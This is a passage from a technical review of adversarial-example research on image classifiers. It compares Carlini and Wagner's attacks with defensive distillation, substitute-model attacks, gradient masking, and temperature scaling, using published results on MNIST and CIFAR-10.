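Gradient descent cannot minimise the L0 distance directly, because the number of changed pixels jumps from one whole number to the next. The L0 attack therefore runs the L2 attack repeatedly on a shrinking set of pixels. In the first round, it may change any pixel. Once it has an adversarial example, it estimates how much each pixel's change helped by multiplying that change by the derivative of f with respect to the pixel. It then fixes the least useful pixel at its original value and runs the L2 attack again on the rest. It stops when the L2 attack can no longer reach the target by changing the remaining pixels.

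The saliency-map attack works in the opposite direction, starting with no changed pixels and adding them. Both searches are greedy. The L0 attack never releases a pixel it has frozen, and Carlini and Wagner say that the final set may not be the smallest possible. But the L0 attack starts from a combination of changes that already works, and it readjusts all the remaining pixels together in every round. The saliency-map attack has to score each pixel before the rest of the changes are determined. The L0 attack also benefits from using the derivative to choose which pixel to freeze. When Carlini and Wagner froze the pixel with the smallest change, without considering its effect on f, the final examples had 1.5 times as many changed pixels.

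Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack took two to ten times as long as their optimised version of the saliency-map attack, but it worked on ImageNet, where they recorded no successes for the saliency-map attack. With random targets, it changed an average of 410 pixels, less than 0.5% of a 299 by 299 pixel photograph.

### Distances on distilled networks

Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the defence on both datasets at T = 100. The table gives the average size of the change for random targets. Every attack in the table had a 100% success rate.

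| Distance | MNIST, ordinary network | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary network | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

The L0 results are well below the 112-feature limit that Papernot and colleagues had used. Changing fifteen CIFAR-10 pixels alters at most 45 colour values. Even the hardest targets required changing an average of only 36 pixels on MNIST and 29 on CIFAR-10.

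For the easiest target, distillation raised the number of changed MNIST pixels from 8.5 to 10, an increase of 18%. Papernot and colleagues had reported an increase of 790% on the same kind of measure.

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value, and describe their L2 attack as slightly less effective on distilled networks and their L-infinity attack as about equally effective. Their description fits the MNIST results better than those for CIFAR-10, where distillation raised both the L2 and L-infinity distances by around 80%. They do not discuss the difference, and comparing one ordinary network with one distilled network cannot show how much of it is due to chance in training. The changes to the images were still tiny, as an L-infinity distance of 0.023 shifts each colour value by at most 6 of the 255 brightness steps.

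They also trained distilled MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and attacked each one with both the saliency-map attack and their own. The saliency-map attack's success rate fell quickly as the temperature rose, as it had in 2015. The average L2 distance that their own attack needed showed no trend with temperature (correlation −0.05). The test did not cover CIFAR-10, so it does not show whether temperature caused the larger distances there.

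### Transfer from an ordinary network

An attacker can also target the distilled network without using its derivatives. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image made to fool one network also fools another that learned the same task. Carlini and Wagner argue that any effective defence must prevent this, because otherwise an attacker can make adversarial examples for a network that is easy to fool and use them against the defended one.

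An image that only just crosses into the target class on one network may not reach it on another, whose boundaries lie in slightly different places. The parameter κ in the margin formula addresses this by setting how far the target's logit must lead every other. When κ is 20, the attack continues until that lead is 20, at which point the first network assigns the target about 500 million times the probability of the next most likely class.

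The researchers tested this with two ordinary MNIST networks, each trained on half of the data. The share of examples that transferred rose steadily as κ went from 0 to 20, then levelled off at nearly 100%. When the second network was distilled, transfer reached 100% only at κ = 40, so the distilled network was somewhat harder to fool in this way but still not safe.

Higher confidence requires larger changes, and Carlini and Wagner do not report how large they were at κ = 40. Another of their experiments, on undefended MNIST networks, gives an idea of their size. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) reports that examples that transferred between two such networks 98% of the time had an average L2 distance of 5.1, compared with 2.05 for examples made directly on an undefended network. Transfer shows that a distilled network misclassifies images made on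 another network, but direct attacks give a better measure of how small a change is enough to cause an error.

### Attacking through a substitute

The transfer test assumed that the attacker had training data for the same task. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) presented an attack that needs only a handful of images and the target network's label for each image it receives. Some of the researchers had also proposed defensive distillation.

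The attacker begins with, for example, 100 handwritten digits, uses the target network to label them, and trains a substitute network on those labels. For each image, the attacker then computes how the substitute's output for the assigned class changes with each pixel. The attacker shifts every pixel by 0.1 in the direction given by the sign of this derivative, and uses the target to label the new image. The new images help the attacker find where the target's labels change. Each round doubles the collection, so six rounds turn 100 images into 6,400. Finally, the attacker runs an ordinary white-box attack on the substitute and submits the resulting adversarial images to the target.

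Papernot and colleagues tried this on a digit classifier trained and hosted by the company MetaMind, without knowing its design. They started from 150 MNIST images and trained a substitute that correctly classified only 81.2% of test digits, but MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples they made on the substitute with the fast gradient sign method. When they started from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, the network misclassified 78.72%. Classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of examples after 800 queries each. All these attacks changed pixels by up to 0.3.

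None of the hosted services used defensive distillation, so the researchers trained their own distilled MNIST networks at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. The fast gradient sign method failed when they computed it on a distilled network but succeeded when they used a substitute, whatever the temperature. This makes sense because the attack through the substitute uses only the distilled network's labels, which do not depend on the temperature at which that network runs. The researchers report the success rates only as curves.

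The distillation test did not include the saliency-map attack, whose examples transferred less readily under tight limits on the number of pixels changed. On an undefended target, examples with 7.14% of their pixels changed (56 pixels) transferred 14.7% of the time on average. The rate reached 55.53% when 28.57% of pixels were changed (224 pixels), twice the 112 allowed in the distillation experiments. So an attacker who wanted to change only a few pixels would have gained less from a substitute model.

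### Gradient masking

Papernot and colleagues introduced the term gradient masking for defences that leave a network without useful gradients, and defensive distillation became the standard example. Such a network still has adversarial examples, and an attacker can find them by getting gradients elsewhere, for instance from a substitute model trained to imitate it.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) distinguishes three ways of masking gradients. A defender can insert a step that has no derivative, such as rounding the pixels to fewer brightness levels. A defender can also make the derivatives so small that they vanish numerically, as distillation does, but attacks on the logits get around this. The third way is to reshape the training error close to each image, so that the local slope is a poor guide to the error slightly further away.

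Derivatives can mislead an attacker without being small. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, describes a form of masking in which one term of the attacker's formula has a much larger derivative than the others and pulls the search in a poor direction. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and proposes ways to measure it. Athalye and Carlini (2018) introduced the related term "obfuscated gradients" for a special case of masking.

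Comparing direct and transferred attacks can reveal masking. An attacker with full access to a network can also use examples made on a substitute, so the best direct attack should succeed at least as often as the transferred one. If a direct attack succeeds less often, it is not making full use of the attacker's access. Papernot and colleagues saw this with distillation, and also with a network they had trained on adversarial examples with shifts of 0.15. Against shifts of 0.3, the direct attack on that network succeeded 10.12% of the time and the transferred attack 38.54%. After training with shifts of 0.3, the two rates were 0.91% and 1.31%, so there was little sign of masking at that size.

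They suspected that distillation reduces the derivatives only close to the training images. Katzir and Elovici's *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* argues that the derivatives vanish at any image the network classifies correctly and confidently, whether or not it trained on it. This fits the large logits better, since they affect every confident prediction.

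Katzir and Elovici also ran a comparison missing from the original evaluation of the defence. They trained only the first network and reset its temperature to 1. They give no figures, but report that its accuracy and resistance to attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were on a par with those of full defensive distillation, so the first network's soft labels had apparently contributed nothing.

In 2015, Papernot and colleagues trained a network on fixed labels, with 0.9 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. The saliency-map attack still succeeded in 86% of attempts, compared with less than 1% after distillation. They believed that distillation did better because its soft labels encode similarities between classes. Logit size is a simpler explanation. A network that matched the fixed labels exactly at T = 1 would have a gap of ln(0.9/0.01), or about 4.5, between its top two logits,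 which is far too small for any derivative to vanish.

Katzir and Elovici also claim that distillation stops non-targeted attacks but not targeted ones. In their tests on a two-class version of MNIST, a targeted fast gradient sign attack succeeded at T = 30 and the non-targeted version failed. The saliency-map attack failed even though it is targeted. They attribute this to a non-targeted part of the attack, in which one pixel of each pair lowers the true class's probability, but the attack scores both pixels together on raising the target's probability and lowering the true class's. The difference more likely arises because their successful targeted attack differentiates the logarithm of the target's probability, whose derivative does not vanish when the logits are large, while the saliency-map attack differentiates the probability itself.

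They conclude more broadly that blocking targeted attacks would also make a network unable to learn, since training and attack rely on the same derivative. This applies only to defences that try to remove the derivative, because a network could keep its derivatives and still need a much larger change to its input before it made a mistake.

Masking should hinder attacks less if they use derivatives only as a rough guide. *Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) found that distillation only slightly improved robustness on two text datasets. It suggests this is because the attack, unlike many image attacks, did not add the derivative to the input, so the derivative's exact values were unimportant.

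### The revised defence of 2017

In February 2017, Goodfellow and Papernot wrote in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* that no completely effective defence against adversarial examples existed yet. A few months later, Papernot and McDaniel conceded in *Extending Defensive Distillation* that attackers could evade their defence in two ways. Adversarial examples made on an undefended substitute model transferred to the distilled network, and Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attacks succeeded because distillation had only masked the derivatives.

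The new version still trains a second network on labels derived from a first, but both networks stay at a temperature of 1 throughout, which removes the original cause of the large logits. The labels now record how uncertain the first network is about each image, instead of the probabilities it outputs.

To measure uncertainty, Papernot and McDaniel use dropout, a technique that switches off a random selection of neurons. Training often uses dropout to reduce overfitting. Here the first network also classifies each finished training image N times with different neurons switched off, which gives N sets of logits. The uncertainty σ(x) is the average squared distance of these sets from their mean:

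σ(x) = (1/N) Σₘ Σⱼ (zⱼᵐ(x) − z̄ⱼ(x))²

The second network has an extra output, an outlier class for inputs that it should reject. Its training label for an image divides the probability between two classes:

- the correct class gets 1 − α · σ(x)/σₘₐₓ
- the outlier class gets α · σ(x)/σₘₐₓ

where σₘₐₓ is the largest uncertainty in the training set and α was 0.9 in the main tests. An image with half the maximum uncertainty gets a label of 0.55 for its digit and 0.45 for the outlier class. Above about 56% of the maximum, the outlier class gets the larger share, so the network learns to reject some genuine digits. The hope is that adversarial examples, which lie away from the training images, will also look uncertain and end up in the outlier class. The defender does not have to generate any adversarial examples, an advantage that Papernot and McDaniel stress.

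The revised defence also adds a term to the training error to deal with very small changes. The term involves a constant κ of 40 and the gap between the correct logit and the largest logit among the other digits. As printed, it has the same value for every correctly classified image, so it could not affect training on those images. The signs are probably wrong, and the intended term is likely Carlini and Wagner's margin with the correct class in place of the target. That term would encourage the correct logit to exceed the others by up to 40, well past the point where standard softmax code rounds the top probability to exactly 1. Although its weight is small, it could bring back some of the numerical problems that the redesign was meant to remove.

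The tests used only MNIST, and Papernot and McDaniel call them preliminary. The defended network classified 97.28% of the unaltered test images correctly, against 98.41% for an undefended one, and rejected fewer than 1% as outliers. On the undefended network, the fast gradient method caused errors on 90.8% of images, the saliency-map attack on 92.2% and Carlini and Wagner's attack on 96.0%. The defended network rejected or correctly classified a large fraction of the examples from the first two attacks as long as their L2 distance from the original images was below 4. Carlini and Wagner's attack still had an "evasion window" at confidence settings between 2 and 2.5, which an attacker is free to choose.

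An L2 distance of 4 is a modest limit for the saliency-map attack. Turning 16 black pixels white reaches it, and the original attack changed about 32 pixels on average. Papernot and McDaniel note that distances above 5 start to alter the digit itself. This may be true of attacks that spread faint changes over the whole image, but participants in the 2015 study could read most digits with up to 112 altered pixels, which can amount to a distance of more than 10.

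To check for gradient masking, they also attacked the network through substitutes with the same design and training data, some defended and some not. Transferred examples caused about as many errors as direct attacks. The original defence had clearly failed this test, so the redesign probably reduced masking.

No independent test of the revised defence appears to have followed. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) repeats the finding that the revised defence is less prone to masking, but does not test it. The closest evidence is in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, where Carlini and Wagner broke ten methods of detecting adversarial examples, including two with components similar to those of the revised defence. This evidence is indirect because one of the two methods trains its outlier class on actual adversarial examples and the other runs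 dropout on every new input, while the revised defence does neither.

The detector with an outlier class caught nearly all examples from the fast gradient sign and saliency-map attacks. When Carlini and Wagner ran their L2 attack directly on the defended MNIST network, it succeeded every time, and the average distance rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. The dropout detector was harder to evade. On MNIST, it caught 96% of the examples from the two older attacks, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary images, and 60% of the examples from a first attempt to adapt the L2 attack to it. That attempt failed because the detector computes its uncertainty from probabilities instead of logits, so no single value of c worked throughout the search. A redesigned attack then evaded this detector too.

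## Conflicting results on the logit version, 2016 to 2019

Carlini and Wagner explained why each version of the saliency-map attack fails on distilled networks. The probability version fails because its derivatives underflow. The logit version doesn't use the softmax, so they attributed its failure to the equal weight it gives every class, a flaw they thought large logits make worse. Two years later, Wiyatno and Xu ran the logit version on distilled networks, and it almost always succeeded.

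### Why larger logits alone change nothing

In their July 2016 paper, Carlini and Wagner wrote that distillation magnifies the flaw and makes the attack "fail spectacularly". In an August paper, they added that slight variations in the logits of very unlikely classes can stop the attack from making any change. Neither paper gives a success rate for the logit version on a distilled network.

The explanation can be checked with a little algebra. Suppose distillation multiplied every logit by exactly T, so that Z′ = T·Z for every image. All the derivatives grow by the same factor, and for any pair of pixels

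α′ = Tα, β′ = Tβ, −α′β′ = T²·(−αβ)

T is positive, so α and β keep their signs and the same pairs pass the two conditions. Every score is multiplied by T², so the same pair still has the highest score. The order of the logits also stays the same, so the attack stops at the same point. This holds at every step, so the attack changes the same pixels in the same order on both networks.

In Carlini and Wagner's own example, a pixel raises the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's by 15 before distillation, and by 1,000 and 1,500 after it. The attack avoids that pixel on either network. They describe distillation as making positive logits about T times larger and negative ones about T times more negative, and the attack behaves the same under that scaling.

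Their explanation works only if distillation also changes how the logits respond relative to one another. In the earlier three-class example, pixel B changed the logits by −1, +1 and −1 and passed both conditions. It would still pass if all three changes were multiplied by 100, but it would fail if the unlikely class's logit instead changed by +150, because β would then be +50. The ranking could also change if the growth factor varied from image to image, since the factor's derivative would then enter α and β.

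Carlini and Wagner measured only the overall size of the logits. The standard deviation of the logits was 1.1 times their mean on the ordinary network and 0.95 times on the distilled one. These similar ratios are roughly what uniform growth would produce, but they do not show how individual classes responded to the pixels.

There is even some reason to expect distillation to help the logit version. During training at temperature T, the derivative of the error with respect to logit i is (Fᵢ − yᵢ)/T, where Fᵢ is the network's output for class i and yᵢ is the label's value for that class. The outputs and the label values each sum to 1, so these derivatives sum to zero over the classes. With ordinary gradient descent, the updates to the weights from any one neuron into the last layer therefore also sum to zero, and the sum of those weights keeps its random starting value.

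α + β is the derivative of the sum of all the logits, so it depends on those fixed sums. If the individual weights grow while their sums do not, α + β becomes small compared with α, and β approaches −α. The condition β < 0 then excludes almost no pairs with α > 0, so the attack is less likely to run out of pixels. The attack would still weight the classes equally and could still prefer a worse pixel.

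Nobody seems to have tested this mechanism directly. It would not hold exactly with optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's updates separately. However, Katzir and Elovici observed something similar in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*. When they distilled a two-class network at T = 30, the two logits for an unaltered image summed to nearly zero.

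### The logit version on distilled networks

Wiyatno and Xu distilled networks at T = 100, with accuracies of 99.44% on MNIST, 91.81% on Fashion-MNIST and 83.55% on CIFAR-10. They attacked every correctly classified test image and set no limit on the number of changes. As in their other tests, they counted only the easiest target for each image.

| Attack at T = 100 | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
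|---|---|---|---|
| Probability version, brightening | 0.1% | 2.6% | 4.5% |
| Probability version, darkening | 0.1% | 2.6% | 5.0% |
| Logit version, brightening | 100% (37.1 changes) | 100% (32.5 changes) | 100% (46.8 changes) |
| Logit version, darkening | 98.7% (42.4 changes) | 95.6% (58.0 changes) | 100% (59.8 changes) |

Wiyatno and Xu's tables use plus and minus signs for raising and lowering pixel values, so "JSMA+Z" is the brightening logit version and "JSMA-Z" is the darkening one. Carlini and Wagner tested a different attack under the name "JSMA-Z".

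The results for the probability version act as a control. They are close to the 0.45% and 5.11% that Papernot and colleagues reported in 2015, so the defence was evidently working as intended. They also suggest that the logits had grown, because the probability version works on networks with logits of ordinary size.

The entropy of the final predictions supports this. Entropy measures how widely a network spreads its probability over the classes, and is zero if one class has all of it. For MNIST images altered by the brightening logit version, average entropy was 0.60 at T = 1 and 0.01 at T = 100. Once the distilled network misclassified an image, it soon gave the wrong class almost all the probability, as expected when the gaps between logits are large.

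The probability version rarely succeeded on MNIST, and when it did, it changed fewer than three pixels on average. Wiyatno and Xu's program stops when no pair of pixels has a positive score, so these successes probably came from images that were already close to another class, where the derivatives had not underflowed to zero.

If large logits magnified the equal-weight flaw, the logit version should have needed more changes at T = 100 than at T = 1. The brightening version needed fewer on MNIST (down from 52.0 to 37.1) and Fashion-MNIST (45.1 to 32.5), and slightly more on CIFAR-10 (up from 42.2 to 46.8). The decreases are consistent with α + β having become relatively small, but with only one network per temperature, they could also be due to chance in training.

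### Could the experiments' designs explain the conflict?

Counting only the easiest target makes an attack look stronger, but this can't explain the whole disagreement. Carlini and Wagner also reported easiest-target results when they tested their own attacks on distilled networks, and they wrote that all the earlier attacks failed on those networks.

The limit on the number of changed pixels is not enough to explain the conflicting results either. The July paper describes the attack with a limit of 112 pixels. Wiyatno and Xu set no limit, but their attack changed an average of only 37.1 pixels on MNIST. Random targets would have needed more. On Carlini and Wagner's ordinary MNIST network, the logit version changed 2.8 times as many pixels for random targets as for the easiest ones. Applying the same ratio to Wiyatno and Xu's distilled network gives an average of about 104 pixels. A limit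 of 112 might have made a considerable share of attacks fail, but probably not nearly all.

Differences in training might have changed the relative responses of the logits. Wiyatno and Xu used the general network design from the distillation paper, but their undistilled CIFAR-10 network reached 84.5% accuracy, compared with 80% for Carlini and Wagner's. Neither pair published the class-by-class derivatives needed to settle the question.

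A simpler possibility is that Carlini and Wagner were explaining a failure of the logit version that they had never measured. They saw the attack's success fall as the temperature rose, but did not say which version they had run. If it was the probability version, underflow explains the fall. Their explanation for the logit version first appeared in the July paper, which treated the logit version as the one that had failed in 2015.

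Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) also found that the attack could fool a distilled network. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, they distilled an MNIST network at T = 50 and attacked it with the CleverHans implementation, allowing changes to 25% of the pixels, or 196. They then showed altered images to 11 people. The study used only images that the networks misclassified as the intended target, so it does not give a success rate.

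The participants never chose the target digit as the most plausible reading of an image made for the distilled network, and they chose it 2% of the time for images made for the ordinary network. Several saw no clear difference between the two sets of images, so the attack on the distilled network probably did not work by drawing a new digit.

Ross and Doshi-Velez do not say whether they differentiated logits or probabilities. The probability version had succeeded in only 1.45% of attempts at the same temperature in 2015, so they more likely used logits. But their higher limit on changes makes the comparison uncertain, especially if the program kept changing pixels when all the scores were zero.

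On balance, the evidence favours Wiyatno and Xu. They reported success rates on three datasets and showed that the defence stopped the probability version on the same networks. Carlini and Wagner's explanation also does not follow from larger logits alone. If Papernot and colleagues had kept the logit version from their earlier paper, they would probably have found in 2015 that distillation did not stop the attack.

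### Attacks without a fixed target

Wiyatno and Xu also tested two variants that do not require the attacker to choose a target. In their non-targeted variant, α refers to the true class and β to all the others, and the sign conditions are reversed. When brightening pixels, the attack searches for a pair with α < 0 and β > 0, so that the change lowers the true class's score and raises the combined score of the rest. It stops as soon as the network predicts any wrong class.

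The maximal variant also removes the choice between brightening and darkening. At each step it computes α and β for every pair of pixels and every class, including the true one, and takes the combination with the highest −αβ. On MNIST there are about 3 million combinations at the first step. The attack then changes the two pixels in whichever direction raises the chosen class's score, or lowers it if that class is the true one.

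When the attack uses probabilities, β equals −α, so the maximal variant chooses the pair with the strongest effect on any class, in either direction. The class can change from one step to the next.

On the networks distilled at T = 100, the choice between logits and probabilities affected success rates far more than the choice of target did. The table gives these rates for the brightening attacks and for the maximal variant, which can either brighten or darken pixels.

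| Attack | MNIST, probabilities | MNIST, logits | CIFAR-10, probabilities | CIFAR-10, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 0.1% | 100% | 4.5% | 100% |
| Non-targeted | 0.1% | 100% | 4.6% | 100% |
| Maximal | 0.1% | 100% | 4.8% | 100% |

The new variants made the logit attack more efficient. On MNIST, the non-targeted variant changed 16.2 pixels on average and the maximal variant 14.7, less than half as many as the targeted attack. On CIFAR-10, both needed fewer than 28 changes.

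Their advantage on undefended networks is less clear, at least for the probability version. In 2018, Wiyatno and Xu found that the non-targeted variant usually took one or two more steps than a targeted attack on the easiest class. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review that again proposes both variants, reports the reverse. In its MNIST results, the targeted attack changed an average of 34.8 pixels and the non-targeted one 17.6. The review says it counted only the easiest target, and does not explain the difference. The earlier result seems more plausible, since Carlini and Wagner's average for the easiest MNIST targets was 17.

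### Logarithms and vanishing derivatives

Ross and Doshi-Velez noticed that distillation affected two forms of the fast gradient sign method very differently. On the distilled MNIST network, the derivatives for the non-targeted form vanished, so the attack left the images unaltered. Those for the targeted form became extremely large, and the network proved as vulnerable as the others. They suggested that the cause was a rule for differentiating logarithms:

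∂(log F)/∂x = (1/F) · ∂F/∂x

When F is tiny, its derivative is tiny too, but dividing by F makes up for this. Katzir and Elovici started from this observation when they argued that distillation stops only non-targeted attacks. They write that the earlier researchers could not explain the difference, but the rule explains most of it.

Katzir and Elovici's derivation uses the derivative of the error with respect to each logit, which is that class's probability minus its label. For a non-targeted attack, which differentiates log F_y for the true class y, all these derivatives vanish when the network is confident.

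A targeted attack differentiates log Fₜ and gives the target a label of 1, so the derivative is nearly −1 for the target's logit and nearly 1 for the true class's. Katzir and Elovici say the derivative for the true class's logit approaches zero, which contradicts their own formula. With the correct values, the attack both raises the target's logit and lowers the true class's.

The probability version of the saliency-map attack differentiates Fₜ itself. By the rule for differentiating logarithms, the result equals the targeted attack's large derivative multiplied by Fₜ, and this product is close to zero.

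These are the derivatives for pixel A in the three-class example when all the logits and their rates of change are 10 or 100 times larger.

| What the attacker differentiates | Factor 1 | Factor 10 | Factor 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| log Fₜ, as in a targeted gradient sign attack | 2.64 | 30 | 300 |
| log F_y, as in a non-targeted gradient sign attack | −0.36 | −6 × 10⁻⁸ | −4 × 10⁻⁸⁵, stored as 0 |
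| Fₜ, as in the probability version | 0.315 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 4 × 10⁻⁸⁵, stored as 0 |

The saliency-map attack can stall even though it is targeted. Whether it stalls depends mainly on which quantity the attacker differentiates.

In Katzir and Elovici's two-class experiment, distillation made the logits about 15 times larger. Only the targeted gradient sign attack worked, which surprised them because, with two classes, moving an input out of one class puts it in the other.

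Suppose class 1 is correct and class 0 is the target, and let v = ∂z₀/∂x − ∂z₁/∂x. The non-targeted attack follows F₀·v and the targeted attack follows F₁·v. The probabilities F₀ and F₁ are both positive, so the two derivatives always have the same sign. The gradient sign method uses only that sign, so in exact arithmetic the two attacks would produce the same image. The difference that Katzir and Elovici saw must therefore come from limited numerical precision.

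A targeted attack can fail for the same reason. Carlini and Wagner found that an older targeted attack, which uses the L-BFGS optimisation method to minimise the error for the target class, stopped making progress on distilled networks. It worked again when they gave it an objective based on the logits. The derivative of log Fₜ should have remained large, so the software had probably rounded Fₜ to zero before taking the logarithm.

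The claim that distillation blocks non-targeted attacks is therefore too broad. Wiyatno and Xu's non-targeted logit attack had already succeeded on every MNIST image they tried. Carlini and Wagner also point out that an attacker who accepts any wrong class can run a targeted attack on each class in turn and keep the closest result. This means a defence that fails against targeted attacks can't be secure against non-targeted ones. Katzir and Elovici (2021) still describe distillation as "highly effective against nontargeted attacks" in *Gradients Cannot Be Tamed*, though they are right that an attack does not need to be sophisticated to get past it.

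The same reasoning helps predict how later versions of the saliency-map attack would behave. The targeted rule of Combey and colleagues multiplies each competing class's logit derivative by that class's probability. On a distilled network, the true class has a probability of nearly 1, so its derivative stays almost unchanged and the others shrink to almost zero. At a factor of 100, pixel A would score about 20,000 and pixel B about 10,000, so the attack would choose A, the better pixel.

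Their non-targeted logit rule multiplies the derivatives of all the wrong classes by those classes' probabilities. On a distilled network these probabilities often round to zero, which would make every score zero. Wiyatno and Xu's simpler rule avoids this problem because it doesn't weight the derivatives by probability.

### Do the two pixels have separate roles?

Katzir and Elovici instead attribute the saliency-map attack's failure to the pixel in each pair that, in their account, is meant to lower the true class's probability. They argue that the derivative for this pixel vanishes, so the attack can't find a suitable pair and stops. But the attack scores the two pixels jointly, and the true class is one of nine classes in β on MNIST, with no special role.

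The misunderstanding may come from an example that Papernot and colleagues used in 2015, in which one pixel mainly raised the target class's output and the other mainly lowered the outputs of the other classes. The attack does not require the pixels to differ in this way, and in the probability version the derivatives for both pixels vanish. Katzir and Elovici also mention that the attack relies on the softmax output, which is enough to explain the failure without assuming that the pixels have separate roles.

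### The unexplained fast gradient sign result

The fast gradient sign method still failed after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T, and vanishing derivatives do not explain why. If distillation had only multiplied the logits by T, dividing them by T would have restored the derivatives of an ordinary network, and the method should have worked again, as the saliency-map attack did.

The size of the discrepancy is unclear because Carlini and Wagner give no success rate. They cite the July 2016 report by Papernot and McDaniel, but that report has no test in which the attacker divides the logits. They also define the fast gradient sign method as a targeted attack, and this form was weak even against their undefended networks. With random targets, it succeeded on 42% of MNIST images and 51% of CIFAR-10 images, even though they searched for the best shift for each image. It never succeeded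 with the hardest targets on MNIST. Some of distillation's apparent protection may therefore have been due to the weakness of the attack.

The results may also differ because researchers counted successes differently. Ross and Doshi-Velez measured the network's accuracy on images from the targeted attack, so any wrong answer counted against the network. Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful only if the network chose the target class. An image pushed towards 8 but misclassified as a 3 would count against the network only under Ross and Doshi-Velez's measure.

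Yu and colleagues later analysed rounding errors in attacks that differentiate the training error. They multiplied the logits by a scale c and calculated how large the useful part of the derivative remained. Before an attack succeeds, the main factor is c(1 − p) for a non-targeted attack and c(p − pₜ) for a targeted one, where p is the probability of the leading class and pₜ is the probability of the target class.

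For logits of 400, 200 and −600, the non-targeted factor is about 10⁻⁸⁷. Dividing the logits by 100 raises it to 0.0012, which a computer can easily store. The targeted factor is nearly 1 before the division and 0.0076 after it, so a targeted attack that computes the logarithm properly did not need the division. This analysis gives no reason for either attack to fail after the division.

Another possible explanation is that the derivative was accurate at the original image but a poor guide to what happened further away. The fast gradient sign method would then fail because it takes a single step based on that derivative. Carlini and Wagner's L-infinity attack fooled the distilled MNIST network with an average shift of 0.18, so adversarial examples existed within the 0.3 that Papernot and McDaniel had allowed. If the network's output curved more sharply around the image, a single step could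 miss them. An experiment could test this by dividing the logits and then taking many small steps instead of one, but nobody appears to have published that comparison on a distilled network.

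## Temperature scaling and sparse attacks in later research, 2017 to 2026

Carlini and Wagner divided a distilled network's logits by a constant to attack it. A year later, other researchers began dividing logits by a constant to make a network's confidence match how often it is right. Both methods work because the division does not change any predicted class.

### Temperature scaling for calibration

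A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it should correctly classify about 80 of every 100 images to which it assigns a confidence of 0.8. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that large networks were usually overconfident, and that making a network deeper or wider tended to make this worse. Training keeps raising a network's confidence even after it classifies nearly all its training images correctly. This makes the logits grow, and a high training temperature makes them grow more.

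Temperature scaling adjusts the confidence of a network already trained at T = 1. The developer keeps the weights fixed and chooses the single value of T that minimizes the same loss function as in training, measured on held-out images. For an overconfident network, this value is above 1.

To measure calibration, Guo and colleagues sorted predictions into 15 groups by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size. Temperature scaling reduced this gap from 16.53% to 1.26% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. A more flexible method, which adjusts the logits with a full table of weights, overfitted the held-back images and widened the gap to 25.49%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still describes temperature scaling as the simplest and most effective way to calibrate a network after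 training.

### Why the temperature of a trained network cannot change its robustness

Let Z be the logits of a trained network and T any positive number. For every image x and every pair of classes i and j,

Zᵢ(x)/T > Zⱼ(x)/T exactly when Zᵢ(x) > Zⱼ(x)

Temperature scaling does not change which class has the highest logit. The softmax gives that class the highest probability, so the network predicts the same class for x at every temperature.

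This holds for every image, including altered ones, so if x′ is an adversarial example for x at one temperature, it is an adversarial example at all of them. The distance between x and x′ depends only on the two images, so the L0, L2 or L-infinity distance to the nearest adversarial example is also the same at every temperature.

The proof requires the same divisor for all classes, but the divisor may differ between images. The proof doesn't cover systems that reject low-confidence inputs, because temperature changes the confidence and so can change which inputs they reject.

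Changing the temperature of a trained network changes the probabilities and their derivatives, which many attacks rely on. If changing only the temperature makes an attack succeed more often, the earlier result understated the network's vulnerability. A defender who calibrated a distilled network would probably get a temperature well above 1, which would restore the derivatives that the probability version of the saliency-map attack needs.

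### What a training temperature changes

A temperature used during training affects the weights, so the proof does not apply to it. A little algebra separates this effect from the growth of the logits. Let W be the weights of the last layer and h the outputs of the layer before it, so that Z = W·h. During training at temperature T, the softmax receives

W·h / T = V·h, where V = W/T

The training error depends on V and the earlier layers exactly as it would in a network trained at T = 1. However, V starts T times smaller than W. It also changes T² times more slowly under plain gradient descent, because the derivative with respect to W is T times smaller than the derivative with respect to V, and a change in W moves V by only 1/T as much.

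Training at T = 100 and deploying at T = 1 is therefore equivalent to three changes to an ordinary network. The last layer starts 100 times smaller, it learns 10,000 times more slowly, and the developer multiplies the finished network's logits by 100. The multiplication cannot affect robustness. The other two changes can lead to different weights throughout the network, and these might make it more or less robust. An experiment has to remove the factor of 100 before it can show which. (The equivalence is not exact for training methods that rescale each weight's updates or shrink the weights.)

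### Obfuscated gradients, 2018

Defences that interfered with derivatives remained common after distillation failed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year, all claimed to withstand attackers with full knowledge of the network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, designs that make the derivatives useless to an attacker. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially.

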